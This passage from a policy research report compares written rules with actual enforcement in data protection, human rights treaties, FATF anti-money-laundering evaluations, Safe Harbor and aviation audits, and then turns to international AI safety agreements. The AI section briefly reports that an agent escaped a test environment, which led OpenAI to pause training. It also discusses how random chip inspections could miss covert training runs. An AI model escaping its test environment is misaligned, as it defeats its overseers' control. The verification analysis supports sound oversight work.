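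McNicholas and Crum then asked whether legislators had waited to see how a foreign law worked before borrowing from it. The most similar pairs of data protection laws came 3.5 years apart on average, compared with 8.75 years for gaming compacts and 28 for bills of rights. They conclude that imitation, more than learning from results, drives many of the new laws. The evidence fits Pritchett and colleagues' account of isomorphic mimicry, but the pattern could also result from economic pressure. If several governments wanted EU approval at the same time, they would copy the same text within a few years of one another.

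Their framework predicts that economic pressure, including the wish for an adequacy decision, produces the most similar laws and the least effective protection. They did not test the prediction about effectiveness, which is the one that matters here.

Researchers who study case histories tend to give more weight to the appeal of the EU's model. Schwartz (2019) found that the adequacy requirement gave the EU significant leverage, which it used flexibly, but that the substance of EU law also helped it spread. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tentatively attributes most of the copying to the appeal of the EU's blueprint to other governments, a process that began with a Council of Europe convention in 1981.

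Statistical evidence for pressure comes from research on "regulatory data protection", which gives drug companies exclusive use of their test results for some years and is unrelated to privacy. *International Coercion and the Diffusion of Regulatory Data Protection* found that countries were much more likely to adopt it if they signed a trade agreement with the United States or applied to join the EU. EU applicants adopted it an average of four years before joining. The study found no support for the explanation that countries were learning from or imitating one another, and leaked American diplomatic cables supported the statistical results. Drug companies lobby hard for this protection and can quickly tell whether a country grants it, whereas few foreign companies have as strong an interest in how Kenya protects personal data.

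### Enforcement in the cross-country data

None of these studies measures enforcement. *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR* calls cross-country research on enforcement scarce. It surveyed 18 data protection authorities and found that almost half had strategies for deterring offenders, but many of those authorities lacked the money or expertise to carry them out. The World Bank paper *Achieving Privacy Costs of Compliance and Enforcement of Data Protection Regulation* compares national enforcement budgets and concludes that governments can afford enforcement, which is some evidence against assuming that every inactive regulator is short of money.

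In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) looked at what the law says, how much it is enforced and what websites actually do, though for only ten countries. They loaded popular websites from a server in each country without clicking on anything and counted connections to companies that track visitors. In countries with opt-in laws, sites may not track people until they agree, so a visitor who clicks nothing should encounter very few trackers.

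On the 420 global sites that loaded everywhere, visitors encountered 4.2 tracker connections per site in Germany and 5.3 in Spain, which both have opt-in laws. The figures were 11.7 in California and 11.2 in Australia, where people have to opt out. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also have opt-in laws, but Yu and colleagues rated their enforcement as low. Tracking in those four countries was in the middle range, as it was in Canada, which has an opt-out rule. These results are consistent with opt-in laws needing enforcement to work.

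The comparison cannot show that enforcement made the difference. Germany and Spain, the only countries rated high on enforcement, were also the only EU members in the group, so they share the GDPR, a separate EU law on cookies and decades of practice. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement of each country's record on tracking. India's act was so new that its regulator had nothing to enforce.

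South Korea is harder to classify. Korean law requires consent, but of the country's most popular local sites, 75.9% connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a cookie banner. The average number of connections was still as low as in Spain. South Korea had the heaviest fines per person among the six regulators compared earlier, yet it may have a large gap in compliance with one of its basic rules. Its regulator concentrates on leaks and large companies, and fine totals don't reflect violations it doesn't pursue.

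No published study appears to test whether countries that passed privacy laws for trade enforce them less than countries that passed them for other reasons. Such a study would need a measure of why each country passed its law, comparable enforcement records and an outcome that does not depend on complaints. The Global Privacy Assembly's *2023 GPA Census* (2024) collects authorities' own answers about their powers, cases and funding, which could supply some of the enforcement records.

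### Governments that sign human rights treaties

Political scientists have studied a similar question about human rights treaties for longer. A government that ratifies a treaty against torture promises to change how its police and prisons treat people. It gains some international standing, and other countries seldom punish it for breaking the promise.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) covers 166 countries over nearly forty years and examines genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not, but the gap was small and violations were common. Among countries with the most recorded acts of genocide, 47% had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 50% of countries with none. Hathaway later wrote in the *Wilson Quarterly* that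 average levels of torture were almost indistinguishable between countries that had ratified the 1987 Convention against Torture and those that had not.

After controlling for factors such as wealth and war, Hathaway found that countries that ratified often had worse ratings than expected, except for full democracies. She argued that a treaty both binds a government and lets it express a position. Where nobody monitors compliance closely, a government can get credit for its position and may even face less pressure to change. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in a 2005 article on government repression between 1976 and 1999. They argued that many governments ratified for show and that abuses sometimes grew worse afterwards, but that campaign groups could still use the treaties to improve practice.

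These results depend on ratings that researchers derive from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, among others. Monitors have become better at finding abuse and less tolerant of it, so a country whose conduct stayed the same could receive worse scores over time. Christopher Fariss adjusted for this in a 2014 article and found that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better practice, not worse. Counts of privacy complaints have the same weakness because they rise as a regulator becomes better known.

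### When the willing sign first

The larger difficulty is that countries choose whether to sign. Suppose there are 100 countries and a treaty that has no effect on any of them. Half would respect its rules anyway and half would not.

| | Sign | Do not sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would respect the rules anyway | 40 | 10 |
| Would not | 10 | 40 |

Of the 50 signatories, 40 (80%) respect the rules, compared with 10 (20%) of the 50 countries that did not sign. A researcher comparing the two groups would find a gap of 60 percentage points and might attribute it to the treaty, although the treaty had no effect.

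Now suppose the treaty persuades five of the ten unwilling signatories to reform. The signatories' rate rises to 90% and the gap to 70 points, but the treaty caused only ten of those points. The bias can also run the other way. If most signatories were abusive governments looking for credit, they would have the worse record, and a treaty with no effect would look harmful. This may explain part of Hathaway's result.

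A researcher who knew which row each country belonged in could compare signatories with non-signatories within each row. In the second example, every willing country complies whether or not it signed, but among unwilling countries, half of the signatories comply and none of the non-signatories do. Researchers can observe wealth, democracy and past conduct, but not how willing a government is. Following the same country over time helps, but a new government may sign the treaty and reform the police in the same year because it wanted to do both.

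The estimated effect of a treaty can depend heavily on whether the analysis accounts for why countries signed it. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment held governments to their policies. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the treaty might screen countries more than it constrains them, since the IMF preferred governments to accept the article once they were ready to comply. When she used a statistical method that allows for unobserved influences on the decision to sign, little of the treaty's estimated effect remained.

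Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal by matching signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing had an effect. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and von Stein's method relies on assumptions about those they can't, so neither result is conclusive. The dispute does show that a high rate of compliance among signatories is weak evidence of what signing achieved. Downs and colleagues had given the same warning about shallow agreements.

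### Courts, campaigners and trade conditions

Simmons addressed the selection problem again in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She estimated each country's likelihood of ratifying partly from features that should not affect torture directly, such as its procedure for approving treaties. The torture convention had little effect in stable democracies, which mostly complied already, or in stable autocracies, where victims could not use it. Practice improved in countries between the two, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of winning in court or organising. The method assumes that those features affect torture only through ratification, which no test can fully confirm.

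Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) also concluded in *Justice Lost!* that human rights laws work best in stable or consolidating democracies and in states with strong civil society, and may fail in the worst cases. Overall, statistical studies have more mixed results than case studies. Hug and Wegmann (2014) discuss the view that researchers' starting theories, as well as their methods, contribute to this difference, because scholars who study how norms spread tend to study cases in which campaigners mattered.

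Hafner-Burton's separate 2005 study of trade agreements is the closest parallel to market-access rules. It covers 177 countries from 1972 to 2002 and distinguishes agreements that merely mention human rights from those that tie trade benefits to respecting them. The EU's agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, which allowed it to suspend benefits, are of the second kind. Agreements with binding conditions were often associated with less repression. Human rights treaties, and trade agreements that mentioned human rights but set no penalty for violations, did not produce consistent improvement.

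Selection could affect this result too, because governments that planned to keep torturing had a reason to refuse the binding agreements. The EU negotiated many of those agreements and gave its partners aid and political attention as well as trade benefits. The study therefore provides clearer evidence for the effect of conditions backed by a large, attentive partner than for the effect of any particular clause.

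### What carries over to data and AI rules

Selection is an even greater problem for research on adequacy than for research on treaties. The Commission is supposed to approve only countries that already protect data well, so a finding that approved countries enforce their laws more than others would be uninformative. Researchers would also need refusals for comparison, and there are few. *Adequacy decisions* (Saluste 2021) counts fifteen countries that had held adequacy talks with the Commission, and all but Australia and Monaco obtained a decision. That count leaves out Morocco and three other African countries that the Commission considered but did not approve, so even the list of failures is uncertain.

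Hafner-Burton's finding about trade conditions is probably the most applicable here, because in both cases a government changes its conduct to keep a benefit. This works only if the partner is willing to withdraw the benefit. The Commission has never withdrawn an adequacy decision over weak enforcement, so a government may reasonably treat such a decision as one of the agreements without consequences. The new AI laws bring no such benefit, and on this evidence outside opinion alone is unlikely to make governments apply them.

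Outsiders can see human rights abuses more easily than misuse of data. Torture victims, their relatives and doctors can talk to Amnesty International. Misuse of data rarely has such witnesses, and no organisation publishes yearly ratings of how companies in 177 countries handle data. The same conditions should therefore work less well for privacy unless someone pays for inspections.

The effect of courts and campaigners that Simmons found should carry over to AI and data laws wherever people know that someone has broken the rules, as in the Kenyan identity card case and Max Schrems's complaints. Korea's rule that companies must tell users about AI could therefore matter more than one would expect from its small fines. People can complain about a system only if they know it exists, so a job applicant cannot sue over a hiring program's decision without knowing that a program was used.

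The claim that signing can make conduct worse depends more on features specific to human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied governments that use violence to stay in power and can use a treaty as cover. Privacy and AI laws mostly restrain companies, and failing to fine a retailer does not give a government a means of repression. The parallel is closer where the law is meant to restrain the state itself, as with population databases and police files. The Kenyan, Turkish and Brazilian laws all make allowances for the state. If the human rights findings apply to data protection at all, the gaps between law and practice should be widest where the law is meant to restrain the state.

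## What on-site assessments and field experiments find behind the paperwork

Most of the evidence on enforcement so far comes from governments, regulators and companies describing their own work. In a few other fields, outsiders test practice directly. Assessors visit supervisors and prosecutors, researchers pose as dishonest customers, and auditors check whether an aviation authority really inspects aircraft. The largest body of this evidence concerns money laundering.

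### Two sets of ratings

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Among other things, its 40 Recommendations require countries to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 countries and territories have committed to the Recommendations.

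Experts from other governments evaluate each country roughly once a decade. They read its laws, visit for two or three weeks and give it two sets of ratings. The 40 ratings for technical compliance show whether the required laws and institutions exist. The 11 ratings for effectiveness show how far the country achieves goals such as keeping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. A country that requires customer checks can therefore get the top rating for its law and a low rating for what its banks do.

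FATF (2022) compared the two sets of ratings for the 120 countries evaluated since 2013. The table gives the share of ratings in the top two grades of each scale.

| Group or subject | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FATF's own members, mostly large economies | 85% | 43% |
| Countries that belong only to a regional body | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 countries | 76% | 21% |
| Ownership of companies and trusts, all countries | 52% | 9% |

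Part of the 55-point overall gap exists because FATF raises a country's technical ratings whenever the country fixes a law, while the effectiveness ratings in this comparison date from the original visit. For example, the share of countries with a good rating on the Recommendation about assessing risks rose from 51% at the time of the visit to 75% afterwards. Even if every other Recommendation had improved as much, which is unlikely, the gap at the time of the visits would still have been about 30 points.

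Assessors also found governments preparing for their visits. Every country has to assess its own money-laundering risks. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment within a year of the visit, and about a third of those had finished it within six months. Many had no time to act on the results before the assessors arrived, though a reviewer who read only documents would have counted the new assessment as progress. This fits the expectation that effort peaks just before a reward or a test.

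Laws have continued to improve faster than practice. FATF's 2024–25 annual report, summarised in NGM's *About the FATF*, puts technical compliance above 75% in every major area of its work. But FATF also found that 69% of countries had major or structural weaknesses in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people who finance terrorism, according to AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (2025).

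The process for setting effectiveness ratings probably softens some of them, because the assessors are officials whose own countries will be evaluated in turn, and they discuss the draft with the government concerned before FATF's members approve it. The assessors also look mainly at supervision, investigations and convictions, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. A high rating therefore shows that the authorities are carrying out the rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules reduce crime.

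### What a listing costs

FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public list. The milder "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The harsher list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026. FATF considers a country for listing if, among other triggers, it has poor ratings on 20 or more Recommendations, or low or moderate ratings on at least nine of the 11 effectiveness goals, with two or more of them low. A country could therefore be listed for poor effectiveness even if its laws fully met all 40 Recommendations.

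Grey-listing works through banks, without forbidding any transactions. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. A small bank usually relies on a large foreign bank, its correspondent, to process payments in dollars or euros. Once FATF lists the small bank's country, the correspondent has to ask more questions about each payment and runs a greater risk of trouble with its own regulator. It may raise its fees, cut credit lines or drop the small bank.

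*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. The loss is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and countries recover only 40% to 70% of it after they leave the list, probably because correspondent banks are slow to return. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated a much larger fall of about 7.6% of GDP.

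Other researchers compared listed and unlisted countries on four measures, including foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and found no significant link between listing and financial harm. They argued that a country list gives banks little new information because banks already buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers. Borrowing a term from Meyer and Rowan, they called the lists' power a "rational myth", meaning that governments change their laws because they believe listing will hurt them.

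What a government believes listing will cost may matter more for enforcement than the true cost, because the inequality used earlier depends on the loss it expects. Fear of being listed has led many states to make terrorist financing a crime. Yet a government that only wants to get off the list has reason to do no more than FATF checks. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

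FATF tries to prevent this by visiting again before it removes a country. Bulgaria joined the grey list in October 2023. In June 2026, FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its action plan and ordered an on-site visit to verify that the reforms had begun and would last. It removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, granted Japan its adequacy decision before anyone had tested how companies applied the Supplementary Rules.

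FATF's evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, is a harder test of FATF's impartiality. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports that assessors gave the country good ratings on nine of the 11 effectiveness goals and 30 of the 40 Recommendations, so its practice scored slightly better than its laws. But they gave it a low rating on the transparency of company ownership, as in 2016.

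Between those two evaluations, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to close the gap by requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. The Treasury expected the rule to cover 32 million companies. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025, when the Treasury exempted them. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The Treasury now expects reports from about 11,667 foreign companies a year and plans to delete the information it collected about Americans.

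The assessors described all this plainly, which the Commission's reviewers have seldom done with their partners, but the consequences are mild. The United States must report on its progress and has three years to complete FATF's main recommendations. With only two low ratings, it is far from the threshold for listing, so its exporters and banks lose little. FATF also has few means of pressing a country whose currency most of the world's banks depend on.

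### Posing as a money launderer

Researchers have tested the rules on company ownership without relying on governments. A shell company does no real business, and if nobody has recorded who owns it, the police cannot trace money that passes through it. FATF's standards therefore call for the firms that set up companies to establish who their clients are, and most countries soon had laws requiring this. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) pointed out in *Global Shell Games* that compliance depends on these firms, not on governments, so they tested the firms.

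The team invented 21 consultants and wrote to firms under their names, asking for help setting up a company confidentially. An earlier paper, also called *Global Shell Games*, reports the full sample of more than 7,400 e-mails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and, if so, whether it refused, asked for the certified identity documents needed to meet the standard, accepted something weaker such as an ordinary scan, or asked for nothing.

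Each firm received a randomly chosen version of the letter. In the basic version, the client came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Each of the other versions changed one thing, so any difference in the replies came from that change or from chance. The table combines the team's summary in AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) with findings from the fuller study.

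| Change to the letter | What firms did |
| --- | --- |
| The client fitted the profile of someone financing terrorism | Fewer offered an anonymous company, but fewer asked for proper documents |
| The client fitted the profile of a corrupt official | Fewer replied, and fewer asked for proper documents |
| The client offered to pay a premium | Fewer asked for proper documents |
| The client mentioned the international rules | No clear improvement overall |
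| The client mentioned the US tax authority | Fewer offered an anonymous company, but fewer asked for proper documents |

Violations and compliance can both fall when fewer firms reply. In an invented example, of 100 firms that receive the basic letter, 30 ask for certified documents, 10 offer a company without any and 60 do not answer. For another 100 that receive the terrorism letter, the figures are 22, 7 and 71. Both kinds of reply are rarer in the second group, but about three-quarters of the firms that answered in each group followed the rules. More firms stayed silent when the client was suspicious, whereas the standard requires them to make closer checks.

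Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens complied significantly more often than firms in the rich OECD countries, which had done the most to write the rules. Firms in poor countries also sometimes did better than those in rich ones. Among incorporation services other than law firms, only Kenya's made it easier than those in the United States to obtain an untraceable company.

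Most US incorporation agents had no legal duty to identify their clients, so the American result shows them breaking an international standard that their country had promised to apply, not a domestic law. In most tax havens the law did require the checks, and the firms' replies suggest that many took it seriously. The havens' governments had been under pressure for years. In 2000 FATF put the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and other small financial centres on its first blacklist, but it never threatened the United States with anything similar. In a related analysis of 1,639 firms, members of the team found that those in tax havens responded when a client mentioned international law. This supports the view that credible threats produce enforcement, though the tax havens were not a random sample, and the result could also reflect the number of foreign clients their firms are used to screening.

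The researchers did not buy the companies, so they could not tell whether a firm that asked for nothing in its first e-mail would have asked for a passport before taking payment. They also could not tell why some firms failed to answer. But random assignment let the researchers measure the effect of a premium or a red flag, which no official review can do, and the firms had no warning. The experiment can also be repeated. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round in 2020–21 that brought the total to over 12,000 requests and allowed a comparison with changes in the rules.

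### Checking the Safe Harbor list

Until 2015, the Safe Harbor scheme allowed American companies to receive European data. A company joined by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles, and the department added its name to a public list.

One year after Safe Harbor began, a study found that the scheme had few members, many of which disregarded important principles, according to *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* by the World Privacy Forum, an American campaign group. The European Commission ordered two studies of the scheme, in 2002 and 2004, and both were critical. The World Privacy Forum found no evidence that the US Department of Commerce had ever audited the scheme itself, and concluded that the Commission took no significant action on its studies' findings.

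In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the Australian consultancy Galexia, Connolly (2008) compared the official membership list with the companies' own websites. Of the list's 1,597 entries, only 1,109 remained after he removed duplicates, expired memberships and companies that no longer existed. He then tested the principle easiest to check from outside, which requires members to give individuals an independent and affordable way to pursue complaints. Only 348 companies passed. Another 206 claimed on their websites to be members when they were not.

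Galexia concluded that compliance had hardly improved since the 2002 and 2004 studies. Its method required no legal powers, and anyone with an internet connection could have repeated it, but it could not show what companies did with the data. A member could have sold its customers' records despite having a perfect privacy policy, or protected them well despite a broken link to its complaints service. The 348 is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many companies kept all their promises.

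The Federal Trade Commission brought no Safe Harbor cases in the scheme's first eight years. In 2009 it acted against six companies for falsely claiming membership, which Galexia (2010) linked to its own earlier report of the problem. In January 2014 the FTC settled with twelve more companies. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* says it is unclear what prompted the investigations but points to Galexia's report of more than 200 false claims. Under such orders, a company promises not to misrepresent its membership again and pays no fine for the first offence.

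These cases were easy to prove because the FTC only had to compare a website with the list. Its broader orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook and MySpace in 2012 also dealt with Safe Harbor promises. Connolly's later counts showed some improvement, but false claims remained common in 2013. The scheme ended two years later because of American surveillance, which neither the audits nor the FTC cases had examined.

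### Aviation safety

Proposals to certify countries on AI safety often use civil aviation as a model because it combines published scores with the loss of market access. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited countries since 1999. Its auditors use several hundred standard questions to examine the national authority that licenses pilots, approves maintenance and investigates accidents, rather than airlines. ICAO publishes each country's score, which is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

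The questions fall under eight headings. Five cover setting up a system, including its laws, regulations and staff training. The other three cover running it by issuing licences properly, monitoring airlines and making them fix problems. As with FATF's two sets of ratings, a reader can compare the two groups to see whether a country's laws are ahead of its practice. ICAO also publicly flags a "significant safety concern" when an authority lets an airline operate without proper checks.

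Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sent its own teams to assess the aviation authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. Countries that meet ICAO's standards go into Category 1, and the rest go into Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

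The FAA has used this power against large trading partners. It downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India had hired more inspectors. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. Thailand's case was more severe. After ICAO audited the country in early 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and ICAO published a safety concern in June. Thailand replaced its regulator with a new authority that October, and ICAO lifted its concern two years later. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and did not restore its rating until April 2025.

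These governments had suffered visible consequences for neglecting an inspectorate, and all three took steps to recover their rating. Since 2006, the EU has also published a list of airlines banned from its airspace.

The audits have limits. ICAO and the FAA announce their visits, so an authority has time to put its files in order. The audits test whether a country supervises its airlines, and accidents are too rare to show reliably whether a higher score makes flying safer in any one country. The FAA also has no reason to examine a country whose airlines never fly to America. Aviation regulators have a stronger motive to check on other countries than data protection regulators do, because an unsafe aircraft may crash in their own territory with their own citizens on board. European inspectors can also board foreign planes at the gate to check their condition, but a data protection regulator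 in Berlin has no similar chance to inspect a file after it is sent to Tokyo.

### Testing companies' privacy practice

Privacy law gives individuals rights, so outsiders can test compliance well by asking companies for copies of their own data. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this in Canada, which has held an adequacy decision since 2001. Its volunteers used an online tool to write to telecoms companies, dating services and makers of fitness trackers. The group reported in 2018 that the replies varied widely between companies, even though the same law applied to all of them.

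The largest such tests come from California, whose privacy act draws partly on the GDPR but is not meant to secure market access. In 2020 Consumer Reports recruited more than 500 volunteers to tell over 200 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, not to sell their data. On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of three volunteers could not find the opt-out link that the law required. In 2025 Elina van Kempen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, requested their own personal data from all 543 brokers on the state's register. More than 40% never answered, an apparent breach of the law. Many of the others asked for personal details they did not already hold, to verify the requester's identity.

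Because the researchers had a complete register, they could calculate what share of brokers failed. Regulators who wait for complaints cannot, since they hear only from people who noticed a problem. An unanswered request is itself evidence of a failure, but a reply is weaker evidence of compliance, because the broker may have left out half of the data it holds and the person who asked cannot tell.

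Researchers can use software to check what companies do unprompted. Yu and colleagues used it to count trackers on websites in ten countries. Irwin Reyes and colleagues (2018) ran 5,855 popular free children's apps and recorded what information left the phone. They concluded that a majority were potentially violating the American law on children's privacy, mainly because of outside code that developers had built in. In January 2020, the month Britain left the EU, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups that five large suppliers provided to popular British websites. Only 11.8% met a minimum reading of the law, under which refusing must be as easy as accepting and no box may be ticked in advance.

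A scan produces the same result for anyone who repeats it, and it can cover companies that no one has complained about. It detects only the traffic between the company and the user's device. A website that sets no trackers could still sell its customer list by e-mail, and some traffic that looks unlawful may have a legal basis that the researchers could not see. Regulators can run such checks themselves. In 2024, 26 authorities from several continents jointly examined more than 1,000 websites and apps and found at least one misleading design on 97% of them. Such a check costs far less than an investigation, but it leads to an order or a fine only if an authority then opens a case.

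### Applying these methods to approved countries

The Commission could borrow most of this for its reviews. If it published a separate rating for enforcement, as FATF does, a new statute could not make up for an idle regulator. The rating would also show changes between reviews, which the single grade of "adequate" hides.

A European authority could cheaply test whether Japanese companies respect the Supplementary Rules by sending access requests to 100 hotels and online shops that serve Europeans. If 20 failed to answer, the true failure rate among such companies would probably be between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to decide whether the regulator has a problem. The authority could also make bookings under invented names, each with its own email address. If an advertiser later wrote to one of those addresses, the hotel or one of its contractors must have passed it on or lost it.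 Neither test needs an inspector in Japan, but both would take up some of the companies' time under a pretence, and the authority would need Japan's agreement to avoid a diplomatic dispute.

Field tests depend heavily on public lists of companies. Connolly could find false claims only because Safe Harbor's members were on a public register, and the Irvine team relied on California's register. Japan and South Korea keep no register of the companies that receive European data, so a tester would have to build a sample from hotels, shops and software firms that advertise in Europe. That sample would miss the subcontractors that hold much of the data.

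None of these designs works very well for studying government agencies. A researcher can pose as a client of a company agent but not of an intelligence service, and scanning a website does not reveal which files the police have copied. People can send access requests to ministries, but the law usually lets the police and the security services refuse them. If the widest gaps between law and practice are in the rules meant to restrain the state, outsiders will still depend on judges, auditors with security clearance and people like Snowden to find them.

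## What the evidence implies for international AI safety agreements

Several proposals for controlling advanced AI would work like the aviation and money-laundering regimes. A country would keep access to something it wants as long as it supervised its AI developers properly. Nobody has built such a system for AI, and existing agreements require much less of their signatories.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

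The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, from a Dutch government treaty register, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory had ratified the treaty by late October. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

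The treaty changes little for the one party that has ratified it. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its own AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier. Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would have done anyway. By that measure, the treaty's depth is close to zero for the EU's treatment of companies. Other parties may choose their own approach. Norway said it would apply the principles directly to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". China took no part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues point out that none of the eleven non-member states that took part were from Africa or continental East Asia.

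Sixteen AI developers made promises of their own by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, defining the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Twelve had published a framework by March 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but did not finish it until August. That summer, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published details of its safety tests. Google replied that it had kept its commitments.

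The promise to hold a model back is harder to judge, because each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI made this sacrifice without any law requiring it, but it alone decided when to stop and when to resume. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted a further ten pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A British foundation drafted them after King Charles III invited the companies to Scotland.

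Governments are still at the proposal stage. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He quoted a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding up development (Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026)). His proposed Manchester Compact has four parts: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants international agreement before it legislates on AI at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement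 on AI regulation* (2026)). A compact would restrain the leading developers only if the United States and China both joined. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, gives little reason to expect that soon.

### Proposals that rest on access or mutual restraint

In a 2023 paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification. A new international organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, as meeting minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification. Trager and colleagues based the proposal on civil aviation, shipping and FATF.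 An import ban would be harder to apply to AI than to airlines, since a customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used a foreign model to design a car.

Under other proposals, countries would restrain themselves if their rivals did the same. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in South Korea's AI law, and require monitoring of every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

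Such a treaty depends on verification. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to show that the fingerprints came from a declared training run. Inspectors would be more likely to catch large secret runs than small ones. Suppose every chip keeps accurate records and inspectors check 50 chips. They would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing a secret run that uses 10% of a country's registered chips, but a 61% chance of missing one that uses 1%. To have a 95% chance of finding the smaller run, they would have to check about 300 chips.

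Random checks cannot find a run on unregistered chips. Mauricio Baker and colleagues therefore suggested in 2025 that governments combine six kinds of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought effective verification was possible, but engineers still had to build much of the equipment and test it against people determined to cheat.

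OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would begin with the companies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers would adopt common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea eight days later. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

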